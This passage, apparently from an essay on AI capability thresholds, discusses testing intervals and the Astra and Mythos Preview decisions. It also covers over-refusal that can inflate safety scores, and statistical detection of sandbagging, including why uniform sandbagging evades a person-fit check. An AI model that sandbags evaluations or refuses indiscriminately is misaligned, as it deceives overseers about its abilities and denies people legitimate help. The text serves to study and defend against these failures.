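A developer that tests only occasionally must allow for growth before the next test. If capability grows by $r$ points a year and the interval is $T$ years, a developer with the costs above needs a margin of about

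$$1.67\,s+rT.$$

With a standard error of 2 points, growth of 14 points a year and six months between tests, the margin is 10.3 points. Testing every three months reduces it to 6.8 points. If growth is 25 points a year, the recent pace of Anthropic's best public models on Epoch AI's scale, testing every six months requires a margin of 15.8 points.

In its first policy, from 2023, Anthropic called for a sixfold buffer in scale between current AI models and a threshold, and for tests every three months. In October 2024 it dropped the buffer because it could not establish the right size with the existing science of evaluation. It also extended the maximum interval between full assessments to six months because the shorter interval had led to rushed testing. A fourfold increase in effective compute, which combines computing power with algorithmic efficiency, would trigger an assessment sooner.

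At Anthropic's illustrative pace of a ninefold increase each year, a sixfold buffer would last about ten months. If the pace doubled, the buffer would last less than five months, so an AI model could use it up between tests six months apart.

Anthropic considered the missing buffer a minimal risk at the time because capabilities were improving fairly smoothly with scale, but said quantitative predictions might become necessary later. This argument depends on continuous growth. If a dangerous skill can appear within a small part of one training run, as copying did in the Pythia models, a buffer gives much less warning.

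Anthropic's current policy requires a risk report every three to six months. The company must also publish a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model, or within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research.

Google sets alert thresholds that should trigger if an AI model might reach a critical level before the next full assessment. It runs a full assessment before first releasing a new frontier model, repeats it for later versions with important new capabilities, and may test more often if progress speeds up. When a model reaches an alert threshold but still seems far from the critical level, Google may move the threshold. This is reasonable if the original threshold was too cautious, but it also makes an inconvenient alert easy to dismiss.

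Someone who believes in mastery states would rely less on distance along a scale and look for precursors. A developer could test the prerequisites of a dangerous skill, or give a model hints, as van Adrichem and colleagues did with small AI models, and track how much help it still needs. Developers can also put safeguards in place during training. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes monitoring all reinforcement learning that gives its more capable models access to tools. This monitoring uses extra computation equal to about 20% of what it monitors. OpenAI announced in November that it trains AI models without internet access and can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

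### The decisions on Astra and Mythos Preview

OpenAI applied something like the decision rule to its model Astra. On August 7, 2026, before the model's release, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical capability in cybersecurity. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company tightened security and paused internal work with Astra that did not meet the new requirements. On September 1, after further tests, it concluded in *Path to Astra* that the model met the Critical threshold. Waiting for that conclusion would have delayed the precautions by 25 days. But OpenAI did not say how probable a capability must be before it "cannot rule it out", so outsiders can't tell whether it would act at 5% or only at 40%.

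In April, Anthropic reached the opposite conclusion about Mythos Preview and automated research. Its standard tests were designed to rule out the threshold if a model failed them. They could no longer help because Mythos Preview beat the marks for four and eight hours of human work on every task that had them. It also beat two of the three 40-hour marks. Anthropic reported these scores for comparison only.

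The other evidence was mixed. In an outside test, Mythos Preview rediscovered four of the five key insights from an unpublished machine learning project, while Claude Opus 4.6 rediscovered two. Limited time may have held the model back, so the result is a lower bound. Anthropic's slope ratio showed an acceleration. In a survey of 18 employees, one thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher, and four gave it a 50% chance of doing so after three months of work on its scaffold. Anthropic suspected that these numbers would fall if it discussed the question with the respondents, as they had for the previous model.

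The deciding factor was the judgement of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, based on conversations with staff and the model's performance in daily work. As one example of the model's weaknesses, Anthropic reported that it ran about 160 more experiments after finishing an optimization task, mostly repeating the same code in search of a lucky measurement. In another example, the model gave two confident but contradictory explanations of a technical point that one quick test could have settled.

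The argument is essentially that an AI model can't replace a senior researcher if it lacks skills such as checking its own work, however high its scores. That is plausible for the first half of the threshold, full replacement, but weaker for the second, since an AI model could greatly speed up research without replacing anyone. Anthropic considered this unlikely, but held its overall conclusion with less confidence than for any earlier model. If a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, the developer needs to be more than 95% confident that an AI model is below the threshold. Anthropic didn't publish a probability or say how much worse it considered a miss than a false alarm.

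Anthropic found it hard to be confident either way about known chemical and biological weapons, but applied strong safeguards anyway, as the decision rule would recommend. Its most drastic step was to restrict the release of Mythos Preview because of the model's hacking ability, which none of the policy's four thresholds covers.

### Item response theory for AI safety

*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) applies the two-parameter logistic model to eight benchmarks that test whether AI models refuse harmful requests, answer harmless ones and tell the truth. The data cover 192 AI models and more than 5,000 items. These benchmarks measure behaviour rather than dangerous capability, but the methods are relevant to both.

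An overall average can be a poor basis for a threshold. In one study, a single factor explained only 47% of the variation in AI models' scores across benchmarks, while three explained 77%. The researchers named the three refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm. Models that refused harmful requests more often also tended to refuse harmless ones more often, so a model could raise its average safety score by refusing indiscriminately.

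The paper also shows how to make tests shorter. An item with discrimination $a$ and success probability $P$ at ability $\theta$ provides the information

$$I(\theta)=a^2P(\theta)\big(1-P(\theta)\big),$$

which is greatest where success and failure are equally likely. An *adaptive test* uses this to choose each new item based on the answers so far. About ten such items predicted the full scores on three of the benchmarks 18% to 34% more accurately than ten random items did.

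The best items for evaluating a model against a threshold are those with difficulty close to it. The standard error of an ability estimate is roughly one divided by the square root of the total information. With a discrimination of 1, 25 items at the threshold give a standard error of 0.40 there, while 25 items that are three units too easy, as on a saturated benchmark, give 0.94. A developer with a 20-to-1 cost ratio would then need a margin of 1.57 units instead of 0.67.

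Rivera and colleagues also tested ways to detect *sandbagging*, in which an AI model deliberately behaves differently under evaluation. They told AI models to be as cautious as possible, either on every item or only on some. They then used a *person-fit* statistic to measure how improbable each pattern of answers was, given the AI model's estimated ability. In a capability test, failing easy items while solving hard ones would produce an improbable pattern.

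The researchers flagged any run less probable than those of 90% of ordinary AI models, which fixed the false alarm rate at 10%. They call this rate a policy choice. The check caught at least 80% of selective sandbagging but only 35% of uniform sandbagging, because a model that sandbags uniformly looks like an ordinary model with a different ability. Comparing the model's estimated ability with its own earlier results caught 84% of the uniform cases, and the two checks together caught at least 94% of each kind.

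Suppose that 5% of AI models sandbag selectively, and that the person-fit check catches 90% of them but also flags 10% of the other models. A flagged model then has a 32% chance of sandbagging, and an unflagged one has a 0.6% chance. A flag is therefore only a reason to investigate, like an alarm from the breakpoint test.

The method is less reliable in the cases where developers need it most. A new frontier model has no earlier results for comparison, although checkpoints might help. The models in the experiment also sandbagged because they were prompted to, and Rivera and colleagues acknowledge that a scheming model could vary its answers more cleverly.

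### Arbitrary cuts and false certainty

Supporters of mastery states object that a cutoff on a continuum is arbitrary. Two AI models that differ by a tenth of a point can end up with different safeguards, though nobody could tell them apart in use. A model can also cross the cutoff without changing, because refitting an index such as the ECI can move the model's score by a few points. Fixing the scale before testing would prevent this, and safeguards that grow stronger in several steps would make each cutoff less important. Defenders of continuous ability can add that societies set somewhat arbitrary speed limits and drinking ages because such a limit is often better than none.

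One objection to latent class models is that they create false certainty. Suppose an AI model completes 8 of 20 dangerous tasks. An analysis that starts from even odds and assumes success rates of 90% with the skill and 15% without it would put the odds of mastery at about 1 in 85,000. But an AI model that succeeds 40% of the time is still dangerous, because an attacker who can make five independent attempts and recognise a success would succeed 92% of the time.

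A defender of the state model can answer, as with the gradual gain over five checkpoints, that an intermediate score is evidence against the two-state assumption, so the analyst should not report the odds. This is a good answer if analysts check for such scores.

Evaluators should also check whether the skill labels are accurate. When Jo and Wilson estimated the skills of seven open models, their diagnosis model attributed poor results on a film recommendation task to weak social reasoning. The same AI models scored markedly higher on social reasoning under a second statistical model, which added a separate skill for world knowledge. Whether an AI model passed a threshold for social reasoning could therefore have depended on which other skills the statistical model included.

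Jo and Wilson recommend repeating an evaluation under other plausible theories of capability to see whether the conclusion holds. If the results differ, a developer can weight them by its credence in each theory. Suppose it gives 90% credence to a mastery analysis that puts the probability of a dangerous skill close to zero, and 10% to a trait analysis that gives a 60% probability that the AI model is above the threshold. The combined probability is about 6%, which is enough to justify action if a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm.
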